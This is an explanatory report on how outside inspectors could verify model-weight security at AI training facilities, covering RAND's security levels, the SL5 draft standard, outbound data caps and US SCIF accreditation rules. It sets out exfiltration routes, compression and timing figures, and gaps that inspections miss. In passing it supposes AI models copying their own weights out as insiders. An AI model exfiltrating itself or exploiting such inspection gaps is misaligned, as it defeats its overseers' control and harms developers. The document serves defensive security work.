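# What on-site inspection can verify about model weight security at an AI training facility

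## Model weights, training facilities and what an inspector does

On-site inspection of model weight security is a proposed form of AI oversight. Outside inspectors would visit a facility where a company trains an AI model and judge whether anyone could steal the model from there. The idea comes up mainly in discussions of an international body that would license the largest training runs, since restricting who may train a model achieves little if someone else can steal it. Governments already do comparable work when they accredit rooms for classified intelligence, as do international inspectors who visit nuclear plants and auditors who check the networks that handle card payments.

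### What a thief would take

A trained AI model consists of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, singles out the weights for protection because they are the product of everything expensive about a model: computing, training data and improvements in method. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Somebody who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the network, and enough computing power to run the model. A thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

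A copy of the weights is therefore as good as the original, and whoever has it can run the model and train it further without doing any research of their own. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls this "immediate, deployable capability". Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and nobody can recall a copy once it is out. By 2024, RAND had counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly.

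The file's size is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Developers have moved from four bytes per weight towards two and increasingly one, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes. RAND also put leading models at "terabytes" in 2024, though it relied on an outside estimate for GPT-4 and expected models to grow substantially.

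Two terabytes of weights fit on a pocket-sized drive. Copying them out takes about 27 minutes over a 10 gigabit per second network link, but about six months over a link capped at 1 megabit per second. This difference is the reason for an outbound limit, a hardware cap on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The limit can't protect trade secrets about training methods in the same way, because an engineer can reveal one in a conversation. The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about outbound limits. Some thought them extremely useful, with little disruption to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

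There is rarely just one copy of a model's weights. During training, the software regularly saves a copy, called a checkpoint, so that a breakdown does not lose the entire run. Checkpoints are frequent because, according to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware in the largest facilities fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed machine can halt a run of several weeks. A checkpoint meant for resuming training usually also holds the optimizer's working values, which can make it several times larger than the weights alone, but a thief can discard those values. An inspector who asks where the weights are should expect to hear of many copies. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways that thieves reach a model, and warns that one such copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security.

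### Inside the facility

The NIST draft, published in July 2026 as SP 800-239, divides the computing side of an AI data center into four zones. Guo and Tomlinson borrow this scheme from scientific supercomputers.

Training takes place in the computing zone, which holds racks of accelerators, the specialised chips that perform the arithmetic. Very fast links connect the accelerators within each rack, and a high-speed network connects the racks. During training, the weights sit in memory packaged with the accelerators, and the chips constantly exchange updates to the weights over these connections. This is the only place where the weights must be available for calculation, which makes them harder to protect here than on a disk. After a job finishes, remnants of its data can stay in an accelerator's memory if nobody clears it properly, and the next customer on a shared machine may be able to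 read them.

The data storage zone holds checkpoints and finished models. It combines local disks, file systems and object storage, a type of bulk store with two basic operations, putting an item in and getting it out. The zone also takes in training data from external stores, and an operator may share models from it with other parties.

Traffic to and from the outside passes through the access zone, where users and administrators log in. An AI gateway routes requests to the model, and data transfer nodes move large files in and out at high speed. The weights don't have to be stored in this zone, but a copy sent to another site would normally cross it, as would a copy that a thief sends out over the main network. Guo and Tomlinson note that high-security facilities can rate-limit these gateways.

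Administrators use the management zone to configure the other machines, control identities, schedule jobs and collect the logs. Nothing there needs the weights either, but an intruder who takes over this zone gains control of the machines that hold them and of the records that would show a theft.

A single site may not contain the whole model, because some developers train one model across several data centers at once. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which connects its sites with dedicated fiber-optic cables. Data about the model then legitimately leaves the building all day, so an inspector also has to look at the other end of the cable.

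The draft covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson discuss supplier and insider threats in passing, but they leave the site perimeter, the building, the systems that run power and cooling, the supply chain and the personnel to a related initiative. This is a large omission for an inspector, because much of what a person can check by walking around is fences, doors, deliveries and people. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* lists facility construction, physical security and personnel among the topics of a workshop the agency held that same month. The draft is also voluntary for private companies, though NIST's security publications have often ended up in contracts and regulation, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). Guo and Tomlinson write that established standards for AI data center security are lacking, so an inspection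 body would have to decide what standard to apply before sending inspectors.

### Six ways out

RAND lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories. Inspectors need broader categories, based on how weights, or the means of accessing them, leave the facility: through the main network, the management network, storage media carried out of the building, tampered hardware, electromagnetic leakage or authorised staff.

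The obvious way to steal the weights is through the main network. An attacker gets in with a stolen password or through a software flaw, moves towards the storage or computing zone, and sends the weights out through the same gateways that carry ordinary traffic.

The management network is easier to overlook, and an auditor who studies only the main firewall would miss it. Servers have a small separate processor, the baseboard management controller, that lets administrators remotely restart a machine, change its startup settings and replace its firmware (the software built into the hardware). These controllers have their own network and work independently of the server's operating system. Guo and Tomlinson cite research that found ways to take over such controllers remotely and move from them into the server.

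Carried media refers to copying the weights to a drive and taking it out of the facility. Guards, searches and blocked ports address this route, and RAND's more demanding recommendations include routine sweeps for unauthorised devices.

Tampered hardware can enter a facility in a delivery or with a visitor. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of the connected device. Malicious firmware is worse for the defender because it runs beneath the operating system and can survive both reinstalling the system and replacing the disk.

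All electronic equipment gives off signals, and a nearby receiver can sometimes reconstruct data from them, a problem security agencies call TEMPEST. This method is unlikely to capture terabytes of model weights, but it might capture an encryption key, which is much shorter. RAND's experts differed widely on how feasible such attacks are. Outside classified settings, data center standards rarely recommend enough protection against them, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*.

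Staff with authorised access can steal model weights without breaking through security controls. An outsider may bribe or blackmail an employee, or send someone to apply for a job at the company, and some employees will act for their own reasons. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Some said weights cannot be secure unless access is cut to the low tens of people, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Guo and Tomlinson would also count autonomous AI agents as insiders.

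Strong security on one route does not make up for weak security on another. If a facility has a perfect firewall but a carelessly guarded loading dock, a thief can still take the weights out through the dock. Inspecting the building also cannot rule out a kind of theft in which the weights never move, where a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions through its public interface and trains an imitation on the answers.

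### RAND's security levels

How much protection model weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND's 2024 study defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop a particular kind of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions of those attackers, which give a rough size for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget |
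|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates; also insiders, who have less money but real access | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million |
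| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND also drew up a benchmark for each level, listing the minimum measures experts thought such a system would need. At SL2, guards protect the data center and the operator logs visitors. SL4 adds hardware limits on output. The SL5 benchmark includes a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone and protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and a separate draft standard has since specified that level in detail.

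An inspector should distinguish a security level from the list of measures attached to it. The level is a prediction that a certain kind of attacker would fail. The list contains measures that an inspector can check, and RAND states that it is neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Expert judgment links the two, and that link is weaker at the higher levels. The people RAND consulted largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. An inspector can therefore confirm that all the SL4 measures are in place without establishing whether a state would get through.

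The dollar figures are also dated. Guo and Tomlinson write that AI lowers the barrier to entry for attackers and makes attacks more cost-effective, so an attacker can probably do more with a given budget in late 2026 than when RAND set these thresholds.

### Examine, interview, test

NIST's SP 800-53A is the US government's handbook for checking security measures. Its fifth revision, released in January 2022 (NIST 2022), gives an assessor three methods. To examine is to inspect, review, observe or study a document, device or activity (NIST, *examine*). To interview is to question the people who run or use the protection. To test is to exercise something under specified conditions and compare what it does with what it should do (NIST, *Test*).

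To examine a limit on outbound data rates, an assessor reads the design, finds the device in its rack and checks that no second cable runs around it. In interviews, the assessor asks engineers which people can raise the limit and when someone last did. To test the limit, the assessor sends a large file to the device and measures how fast the data comes out. The strength of this evidence depends on the assessment's depth and coverage, which NIST uses to scale rigor in a related guide for contractors' systems. For example, a thorough test of one link provides little evidence about forty others.

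Control assessments should determine whether a protection is implemented correctly, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome. They are "not about checklists", according to the announcement of the draft revision of NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021). An inspector can establish much of whether a protection is implemented correctly by examining it. Establishing whether it operates as intended and produces the desired outcome usually requires a performance test, a trial of whether the protection works. For example, an inspector can see a camera on a wall but has to walk past it to learn whether anybody is watching the screen.

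It is harder to verify that the protection worked all year, because a visit provides evidence only about the days it covers. Suppose an alarm is switched off for *d* days at some random point in the year, and inspectors come once, for *v* days, on unrelated dates. The chance that the two periods overlap is about (*d* + *v* − 1)/365. For a five-day lapse and a three-day visit, that is 7/365, or just under 2 percent. For a two-month lapse, it is about 17 percent. Both lapses are far longer than the half hour a thief needs to copy the weights over a fast link.

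For the rest of the year, inspectors depend on records such as entry logs, camera footage, alarm histories and repair tickets. The operator normally produces and keeps these records, so their value depends on whether the operator or an intruder could have altered them. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes hardware protection of the monitoring logs for this kind of reason. Guo and Tomlinson similarly criticize conventional auditing for relying on "point-in-time snapshots" while AI systems keep changing, and they call for automated logging in real time. Nuclear inspectors use cameras, seals or resident staff to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what happened between visits.

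Visits also differ in how much warning the operator gets. The operator has days or weeks of notice before an announced visit, hours before a short-notice visit, and none before an unannounced visit. Warning matters most for things the operator can fix quickly, such as a guard roster or a firewall rule, and hardly at all for things that are slow to change, such as the thickness of a wall.

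## The SL5 draft standard read as an inspector's checklist

RAND's benchmark for SL5 is not detailed enough to inspect against. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since turned the level into 43 specific requirements in a draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a project of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology that began in March 2025. Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, lead the task force. About 100 people work on the technical side, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. The draft's acknowledgments include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency.

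The companies that an inspector would visit therefore helped write the draft standard. Their involvement makes the requirements more likely to be workable, but it is also a reason to examine closely whatever the draft lets the operator choose.

The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. This first version of the standard covers only what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and a vetting organisation, so a facility could meet every requirement in it and still fall short of SL5. The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security measures. It keeps NIST's wording and adds guidance and stricter values. The Foundation for American Innovation also recommends this approach for AI data centers. An overlay suits inspectors because NIST's assessment handbook already covers the underlying measures, so they need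 new procedures only for the additions.

The draft is still at version 0.1. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) updated a web edition on June 4, 2026 without changing the version number, and no later version appears to be public. RAND has been preparing a standard for SL3 but does not appear to have released the text. NIST's (2026) program for its July workshop lists a talk on it by Jair Aguirre of RAND. The SL3 standard matters because few companies are likely to be near SL5. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most leading labs were somewhere between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also puts current best practice below SL5.

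### The attacker and the layout

The draft assumes RAND's SL5 attacker, an operation with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. Their expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, and a state backs them with infrastructure and access developed over decades. Such an attacker may have people at a supplier or on the staff before the building opens, so an inspector is looking for weaknesses that someone may have had years to hide. Thiergart and colleagues also treat AI models that try to copy themselves out as a kind of insider, but this version of the draft has no measures specific to them.

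The computers form an SL5 Network that is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. It contains one or more Weight Enclaves, which hold the machines that can read the weights. Training, fine-tuning, running the model and research on its internal workings all happen in these enclaves. Researchers work from the wider SL5 Network, where they can try out new code more freely. They can send code and questions into an enclave and get results back, but the link out of the enclave is deliberately slow.

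Every machine and desk on the SL5 Network must be in a hardened space called a Red Zone. The operator builds Red Zones to an applicable subset of ICD 705, the US directive for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Areas with no network path to the protected information are Black Zones, which can be in the same building.

The term "air gap" is slightly misleading here because the SL5 Network can extend to other data centers and to offices over encrypted long-distance links. A fiber leaving the building may therefore be compliant, but an inspector has to establish that it ends at another compliant site, which can't be done by visiting one building. Each Weight Enclave, by contrast, must fit inside a single facility and can't have a direct network connection to another enclave. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, so an inspector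 does not yet know which boundary to inspect.

### What a visitor can see or measure

Doors are the easiest item to check. Every Red Zone entrance and exit needs a vestibule with two interlocking doors, multi-factor authentication and sensors that detect a second person slipping through. An inspector can count the entrances on the floor plan, visit each one and try to follow a colleague through on one badge. This takes minutes per door, and the operator can't easily rebuild a vestibule after the inspectors leave.

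The draft standard requires the walls, floor and ceiling to form a continuous barrier, with no gaps created by pipes or ducts. It prohibits windows except where safety codes require them, and it sets a level of soundproofing. Inspectors can look at all of this and measure the soundproofing, but they can't see inside a finished wall.

Racks that process the most sensitive models need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. A technician can check this with a transmitter inside the rack and a receiver outside. Thiergart and colleagues are still unsure whether racks need the full 100 decibels.

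The draft bans wireless devices from Red Zones and requires staff to remove or disable the wireless parts of all equipment. Removal is better for inspection because someone who opens a server can see that the radio card is missing, whereas a disabled card may need only a change of settings to work again. A radio sweep also helps, but it finds only devices that transmit during the sweep.

Each link between sites must pass through at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one company's device does not expose the traffic. Both must be validated at Level 3 or higher under FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic equipment. An inspector can read the labels, look up the certificates and trace the cable to confirm that traffic passes through both devices. The draft lists as an open question whether two such devices would stop a leading state.

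Inspectors can run a proper performance test on the alarms by setting off a sensor and timing the guards' response. The draft adopts the response times for classified rooms, which are five minutes if sensitive material is in the open and fifteen if it is in approved containers.

The inspectors would also be subject to these rules. Anyone without the highest staff clearance needs a continuous escort inside a Red Zone and a log of everything they do. The ban on wireless devices would cover the inspectors' phones and some of their instruments, so they would have to agree on equipment with the operator before the visit, and the operator would learn from this what they intend to measure.

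### What a visitor can only sample

Vetting takes months and leaves written records. The draft sorts positions into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modeled on the one for US government clearances, and at the top two levels investigators also interview the candidate and references. The operator rescreens staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Inspectors can pick names from the access list, pull the files and check that the interviews took place on time. They can't repeat the investigations, so they learn whether the operator followed its procedure but little about whether the person is trustworthy.

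The vetting procedure itself may also be too weak, even if the personnel files are perfect. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private companies can't vet people as thoroughly as a government can, and that operators may need government help. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that US clearances are too slow for AI companies, which also depend heavily on foreign staff.

Two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone at all times. Staff will follow this rule during the visit, but an inspector can check other days by comparing badge records with video for a random sample of entries. This check is good at finding habitual violations but would probably miss a single theft. A sample of 300 entries has a 95 percent chance of including at least one violation if staff break the rule in 1 percent of entries, but only a 3 percent chance if they break it once in 10,000 entries. Both figures assume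 that nobody has altered the records.

Only software that the operator has tested and cryptographically signed may run inside the enclaves. An inspector can try to start an unsigned program on a few machines, then choose some approved programs and ask for the test results behind each signature. These checks give good evidence that the signing system works, but weaker evidence that the signed software is safe, because an attacker may be able to leak data by chaining together permitted operations that are each harmless alone. Thiergart and colleagues write that current products lack a defense against this.

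Supplier records are similar. The operator must list its direct suppliers, rate how critical each one is and pass its security requirements down to subcontractors. Inspectors can trace a few parts back through invoices and contracts, but they will find fewer records at each step, and the tracing ends at companies that have no obligation to let them in.

### What a visitor can hardly verify

Some of the draft's strongest requirements apply inside the AI chips, or accelerators. An accelerator gets its data and instructions from an ordinary processor called the host. Hosts run a lot of software and are easier to break into, so the draft requires the accelerator to block the host from reading its memory, even if an intruder fully controls the host. A tester can try to read the memory from the host and confirm that the attempt fails, but this shows only that the methods the tester tried don't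 work.

The alternative is attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about its identity and software with a key installed by the manufacturer. This lets an outsider check thousands of chips without opening any, but the outsider has to rely on the manufacturer. Attestation also can't add a feature that the chip lacks. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on the host's processor, and commercial designs do not try to resist physical attack. An inspector who applied the draft literally might have to fail every facility that uses such chips.

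Manufacturing is even harder to check. Someone who alters a chip at the factory can add a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. The draft calls for X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests on critical hardware, but these require a laboratory and can cover only a sample. Much of this work should happen before the hardware reaches the data center. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposes that the US Department of Commerce map the supply chains of AI data centers and discourage the purchase of components from China.

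Inspectors also can't show that the approved link is the only path out. They can confirm that link by finding one cable, but to rule out others they would have to account for all the cables, ports, management controllers and radios in a building with many thousands of machines, and for anything behind a wall. The facility's drawings help, but a hidden link would not be on them. Inspectors can report that they searched certain rooms in a certain way and found nothing. A thief with a fast connection would need only one missed cable to take the weights, as the outbound limit calculations show.

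### The outbound limit

The limit caps how much an attacker can steal, even if the defender does not recognise the attack. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) illustrates, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Anthropic already uses such limits. Thiergart and colleagues put the cap at the boundary of the Weight Enclave and require hardware to enforce it, so that an intruder can't lift it by changing a software setting.

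Copying a hypothetical 2-terabyte model (1.6 × 10¹³ bits) at 1 megabit per second would take 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 185 days.

A thief can shorten this by compressing the file. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work by Brown and Mazieka, who found that about 1 bit per weight is probably achievable, assuming the thief can retrain the model afterwards to repair the damage from compression. If the 2-terabyte model stores 16 bits per weight, this would shrink it to about 125 gigabytes.

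| Speed of the link | Full file (2 terabytes) | Compressed to 1 bit per weight (125 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Mbit/s cap | 185 days | 11.6 days |
| 10 Mbit/s cap | 18.5 days | 28 hours |
| One uncapped 400 Gbit/s link | 40 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

These times assume that the thief can use the whole link. A thief who hides in ordinary traffic and uses a tenth of a 1 Mbit/s cap would need about five years to send the full file and about four months to send the compressed one. The SL5 attacker has years to work and could wait four months.

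The draft sets no figure for the cap. Operators are to choose one that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", given the model's size and the likely attacker. An inspector therefore can't check a reading against the standard until somebody decides how far a thief could compress the weights and how long a stolen copy would stay valuable. Thiergart and colleagues claim that the cap prevents theft of the weights even if nobody notices the attempt. Given the compression figures, this claim seems too strong for a cap of 1 Mbit/s, though it could hold for a lower one.

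The cap can only be as low as legitimate outbound traffic allows. At roughly four bytes of text per token, 1 Mbit/s carries about 31,000 tokens a second, which might be enough for an internal research group. Operators can reduce the traffic by discarding the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer. Text also compresses much better than weights, so compression helps the defender more than the attacker. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes a design that reduces traffic further, in which the strongest model only answers narrow questions from a weaker model outside, which writes the full text.

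An inspector can easily measure the cap by sending a large file through the boundary and timing it. NIST's underlying text already requires operators to run tests of this kind, at intervals they choose. The result holds only until somebody changes the wiring. After the inspectors leave, a technician could connect an uncapped fiber, copy the weights out in 40 seconds, and restore the original wiring before the next visit. The test therefore proves little unless any re-cabling of the boundary would be noticed. Inspectors could seal the ports and the limiting device and leave a camera on them, or the limit could be built into something harder to replace. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the same difficulty about speed limits between groups of chips, which would need a more permanent basis than networking equipment if they had to last for decades.

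Aarne, in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, suggests combining tamper-evident cameras, access logs and chip attestations into a record that outsiders can check. But the SL5 draft bans cameras, microphones and video conferencing equipment from Red Zones. The ban seems to be aimed at conferencing equipment, but read literally it would also exclude an inspector's camera, so the standard would need an exception.

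Even a permanent cap does not stop someone from carrying data out on a drive. Copying the 2 terabytes to a pocket-sized drive takes about 33 minutes at 1 gigabyte per second. The draft makes such drives more common, because any transfer too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues raise the possibility of training across several sites by carrying drives between them every day. Guards at such a facility would be used to seeing drives leave. An inspector would have to match the drives that left with those that arrived and find out who holds the encryption keys, since an encrypted drive is of little use to a thief without them.

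### The operator's security chief as accreditor

A government official normally decides whether a room may hold classified intelligence. The draft gives this role to the operator's own chief security officer or site security manager. The Task Force may have had little choice, because a private company can't simply order a government accreditation for a building that holds no classified information. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

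The security chief's judgment is open to doubt because he or she works for a company that loses time and money if the facility fails, and would often be judging his or her own decisions. The operator also decides which models need SL5 protection, which parts of ICD 705 apply, how tight the outbound limit is and how often to test it. It could meet the draft standard by setting a generous limit and leaving a valuable model off the list of those that need protection. An international body would need to make these decisions itself before sending inspectors.

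The security chief is on site all year, which is a big advantage over any visitor. He or she knows the staff and can have someone look at a suspicious cable the same afternoon. Replacing this knowledge with a three-day tour would be wasteful. An outside inspector is more useful for checking the chief's evidence, for instance by choosing which records to pull and which alarms to trip, and by comparing the results with those from other companies.

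Outsiders can also have powers that an employee lacks. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) draws on expert interviews and a study of seven US systems for enforcing security rules, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, to sketch four options for AI. In the option it rates highest for security, a government regulator inspects sites in person, commissions independent attempts to break in and can suspend a company's operations. It rates self-regulation lowest. These ratings are the researchers' judgments about hypothetical schemes, and the highest-rated option is also the most burdensome for companies. But the break-in attempts would add something, because a government team may know attack methods that a company's security chief has never seen.

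None of this helps much with the chips. An independent inspector is no better placed than the security chief to see inside an accelerator.

### RAND's design for inference centers

Building a facility with less in it to inspect also makes inspection easier. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a design for SL5 facilities that run already trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which carry data in only one direction. Each part has only the features it needs, and engineers use mathematical proofs to check the most critical ones. RAND believes that operators could build such centers now with proven technology, but it recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next steps.

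*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a March 2026 slide deck by Comer (of RAND) and Young, reaches similar conclusions. It starts from the losses that a data center must prevent and removes every step and feature that the data center can do without. The resulting design has fixed software, no networking, tightly restricted deliveries and very few people on site. The slides conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose system, which is roughly the SL5 draft's approach, "has limited upside".

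An inspector would probably find such a building easier to judge. A diode can physically limit data to one direction, for example with a light source at one end of a fiber and only a detector at the other, and someone who opens the box can see that there is no return path. A firewall relies instead on rules that an administrator can change in seconds. If the software never changes, inspectors can compare it with an approved copy on each visit and treat any difference as suspicious. Having few people on site also leaves fewer personnel files to sample. Specialists can check the proofs before the trip, although someone must still confirm that the installed component matches the design in the proof.

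A diode controls the direction of data but not the amount. An inference center has to send answers out, and a diode that lets answers out could let weights out too. The outgoing link therefore still needs a cap on the amount of data or a strict check on what passes through it.

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design is especially poorly suited to training. Researchers change the code throughout a project, and at the largest sites hardware fails daily, so technicians and spare parts come and go. A training facility also produces new weights for use elsewhere, whereas a finished model can arrive at an inference center once and never leave. The training facility's operator therefore needs an authorised way to take a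 complete copy out of the building, and inspectors have to account for every copy that leaves that way.

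## Accrediting rooms for classified work in the United States

The SL5 draft borrows its building rules from ICD 705, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies. A room or building that the agencies approve under this directive is called a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF. The directive, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), sets uniform physical and technical requirements for every SCIF. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the details in more than 100 pages.

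### Approval before construction

An accrediting official at one of the agencies decides whether a room may become a SCIF. The official should be involved before anyone draws up construction plans, orders materials or signs contracts. A site security manager writes a construction security plan, which sets out who may work on the site, how guards check them and how the builders protect the drawings. The official must approve this plan before the construction contract is awarded, and must approve the design before work starts. A specialist in electromagnetic leakage also reviews the drawings and recommends any shielding. During construction, the security manager inspects the site periodically and must report departures from the plan to the official within three business days.

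For SCIFs built inside the United States, the construction specifications give preference to American companies and citizens, and list identity checks, random searches and vehicle inspections as options. The rules for SCIFs abroad are much stricter, presumably because a foreign intelligence service could have people among the builders. Specially trained technicians with top-secret clearances watch the uncleared workers, including when those workers fill trenches or bring utility lines through the perimeter. Only Americans with security clearances may do the finishing work, which includes closing up the walls.

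Materials for SCIFs abroad get similar treatment, since an adversary can bug an object before it arrives, as Soviet intelligence did with typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow. If builders can't inspect a material properly, they can ship it securely or have cleared Americans buy it locally. An escorted shipment counts as compromised if the escort loses sight of it. Local buyers take stock off the shelf, choosing at random among several suppliers, without giving notice or mentioning a SCIF. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center also warns them against returning to the same shops, because a hostile service could notice the pattern. Random buying works for plasterboard because many shops sell it, but it would hardly work for AI accelerators, which come from a few manufacturers in large orders that name the customer.

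### Why the checks come before the walls close

The standard SCIF wall consists of three layers of plasterboard on studs, with sound-deadening material in the cavity. A stronger version adds steel mesh, welded or screwed to the studs every six inches, or a layer of plywood. Once the wall is painted, an inspector cannot tell by looking which version it is, or whether the cavity contains a cable or a microphone. An inspector who was there while the wall was open could have checked all of this in minutes.

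The specifications make an exception for air ducts. Any large duct through the perimeter needs bars or a similar barrier, and the builders must install an access port so that someone can inspect the barrier later. A standard for AI facilities could similarly require access panels wherever cables cross the boundary of a Weight Enclave. Installing these panels during construction costs much less than adding them afterwards.

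An inspector who first arrives after a data center is finished would find the American precedent hard to follow. When a SCIF abroad expands into space that has not been guarded to at least the secret level, builders must first carry out "maximum demolition" there, and a technical team then searches the space for surveillance devices. Operators are unlikely to strip a working data center this way.

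The inspector could instead open a sample of the walls. Like checking a sample of badge records, this would probably reveal a repeated fault, such as mesh left out of every wall, but miss a single hidden cable. The inspector could also rely on construction records such as photographs, delivery notes and lists of workers. The security manager of a SCIF abroad has to keep a list of everyone who worked on the project, which becomes part of the accreditation file. A commercial data center may have no such list, and if it does, the operator or its contractor will have drawn it up without an outsider watching.

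Shielding raises the same problem. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that a 2025 overhaul of the SCIF rules requires radio shielding inside walls, ceilings and doors, and that many existing SCIFs would need a complete rebuild to comply. *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission*, from the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield, reports that a memo of May 4, 2026 withdrew the requirement for contractors to submit upgrade plans. The 2021 specifications remain in force until a revision appears. Even the US government, which can impose conditions on its contractors, has found it difficult to get the inside of finished walls changed on a schedule.

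An international body would therefore do better to start with sites that are still being designed. It could make early registration a condition of a later training license and send inspectors before the walls are closed up. Existing data centers would need a weaker kind of approval, which should state that no independent inspector saw inside the walls.

### What the inspector can measure

The main document for a finished SCIF is the fixed facility checklist, a 21-page form from ODNI. It is mostly yes-or-no questions with space for explanations. One question is whether the walls run from the true floor to the true ceiling, meaning the structural slabs rather than a raised floor or suspended ceiling. Others cover how many minutes the guards take to respond, whether anyone tests the response, and whether the builders followed the construction security plan. The questions are addressed to the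 room's occupants, so a completed form is their own account of the room. The accrediting official or a deputy must then inspect the room before accrediting it.

The specifications turn many of the answers into something an inspector can measure.

| Item | Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Walls | Continuous from true floor to true ceiling | Look above the suspended ceiling and under the raised floor |
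| Floor and ceiling | Same strength and soundproofing as the walls | Compare with the drawings; look for openings |
| Soundproofing | Nobody outside can understand loud speech inside | Play sound inside and measure it outside |
| Motion sensors | An alarm in at least three of every four trials | Walk four steps at one step per second, stop, repeat |
| Door sensors | An alarm before the door opens by more than its own thickness | Open the door slowly |
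| Cables | A label or log entry giving the precise use of each one | Trace cables from the point where they enter |
| Badge system | Lets in the wrong person at most once in 10,000 attempts | Read the manufacturer's written certificate |
| Visitors | A log with name, citizenship, purpose and time, kept for two years | Compare the log with other records |
| Guards | Arrival within 5 or 15 minutes | Set off an alarm and time them |

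Most of these checks take minutes and need simple equipment, but some establish less than they seem to. The motion test uses a person walking at normal speed, so it doesn't establish that the sensor would detect someone crawling. The badge system's error rate is impractical to test on a visit. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, an inspector would need about 30,000 attempts without an error, which would take 83 hours at ten seconds each. This is why a certificate is enough under the specifications.

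The cable rule partly addresses the risk of a hidden connection, which worried inspectors checking the outbound limit. Under the specifications, telecommunications cables should enter through a single opening where possible. Workers must remove unused metal conductors or strip and ground them, and must disconnect and cap unused fibers. An inspector can then treat any unlabeled cable as a violation without working out what it does. But the rule was written for offices, and a data center has so many cables that checking every label would take far longer than a visit. The rule also doesn't help inspectors find a cable that bypasses the approved opening.

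### Five minutes or fifteen

The SL5 draft takes its two response times from the US rules for SCIFs. Guards must respond within five minutes under open storage, where material can stay out, and within 15 minutes under closed storage, where staff lock it away. Accrediting officials can extend the five-minute limit to 15 if the SCIF has "security in depth", meaning outer layers of protection that raise the chance of detecting intruders before they reach the room.

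Model weights in a running data center are closest to open storage, because operators can't lock the memory of thousands of accelerators in a safe overnight. A fenced compound with a controlled gate can count as security in depth. Most large data centers probably have one, so an operator could meet the American rule for open storage with a 15-minute response.

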